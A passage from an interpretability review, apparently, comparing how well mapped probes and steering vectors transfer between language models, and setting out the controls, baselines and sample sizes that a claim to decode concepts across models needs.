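For truthfulness and sentiment, mapped probes kept more than steering vectors in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this difference comes from the AUROC ceiling effect mentioned earlier. On a direct measure of the separation between the groups, mapped probes kept 65–79% of it, and they kept more than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases.

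The 12 cases also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them. By thresholds the researchers set in advance, nine cases were inconclusive, one showed good transfer for the probe only, and two for both the probe and steering. The maps' poorer fit on the concept texts may explain part of the loss in steering. The safest conclusion is that reading tended to survive the mapping better than steering did in these three models.

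Cosine was a poor guide to either. Mean-difference vectors for sentiment, mapped into Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no better than vectors from shuffled labels, but they had about 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector apparently lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment. Closer to the detector end of the family, the mapped directions and Gemma's agreed, with cosines of up to 0.50 and 0.64. A researcher who named concepts by their nearest mean-difference vector would have concluded that this transfer had failed completely.

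To both read and steer, a researcher therefore needs a map that follows the right transfer rule and a source vector that suits the role. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped a source direction near the best probe as a steering vector, it had only 15–56% of the effect of the target model's own mean difference for truthfulness, and 60–95% for sentiment.

A rotation would at least remove the need for two maps. In 10 of the 12 cases, probes moved by a Procrustes map did about as well as those moved by regression. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes mapped into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the Procrustes map, compared with 86% and 91% with regression. The study did not test steering with the rotation.

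### Which tests a decoding claim needs

A claim to have *read* a concept from model A does not require the mapped vector to work inside model B. The researcher can compare the mapped vector with B's labelled vectors, or apply B's probes to it, without running B's later layers. The truthfulness results at layer 28 show that information can be easy to read at a layer where intervening on it has almost no effect.

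Injection matters when the reading method depends on it. A verbalizer takes the mapped vector as input, so errors in the vector's length or in sensitive directions can spoil the description. The same errors can affect Lindsey's method, in which the model reports on an injected concept. Injection is also the right test for steering B or sending messages between models.

The direct way to test whether A uses the concept is to remove or change the direction in A and see whether A's behaviour changes, which requires no map. A researcher can't learn this by injecting a vector into B.

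Successful injection doesn't prove that a concept was read correctly, either. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", abstentions on uncertain errors rose by 18–44 percentage points, but a random direction with the same side effect also raised them by 1–9 points. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests steering methods on rules that a model already applies correctly, and finds that they often push all answers towards one label instead of repairing the reasoning. A vector that merely made a model answer "no" more often could therefore look like a successful transfer on a test where "no" was usually right.

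A decoding claim needs a test on held-out concepts, with candidates that are hard to tell apart. Cárdenas Piepereit's bicycle example shows why unrelated candidates are not enough. The candidates for "bread" should include "cake", "flour" and "toast", and the researcher should report separately how often the map finds the right category and how often it finds the right word.

The next requirement is a control map fitted on shuffled pairs, though a complete shuffle may be too easy to beat. A stricter control shuffles pairs only within each category, so food words in A are paired with other food words in B. A map fitted on these pairs can still learn the categories, but not which food is which. If it names held-out concepts as well as the real map does, the test has shown only that the real map transfers categories. The untrained network used as a baseline in Cárdenas Piepereit's retrieval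 test doesn't check for this.

The third requirement is a *text-only baseline*, which gives another model everything that A has read and written but none of its hidden states. For the prompt "Tell me about bread." the baseline will name bread every time. A mapped vector that also gives "bread" confirms that the map works, but it adds no information beyond the prompt. To show that decoding reveals more than the text, researchers need a concept that is absent from the text. They can add a concept vector to A's hidden states while leaving the prompt unchanged. The text-only baseline should then fall to chance, and any decoding accuracy above that level must come from the hidden state.

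The source model's own probe needs the same ceiling check as the target's. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested transfer between 17 languages, and the probes for four of them did no better than chance even within their own language. A low transfer score for one of those four would be no evidence about whether the languages share a representation. Steering also worked in that study, but unlike probe transfer, its strength did not vary with the distance between languages, which is another reason to test reading and steering separately.

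Finally, the test set has to be large enough. With 20 held-out concepts and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing this to 5 points takes about 385 concepts. Retesting the same 20 with different random seeds or prompts doesn't replace testing more concepts, because the uncertainty is mostly about which concepts transfer.
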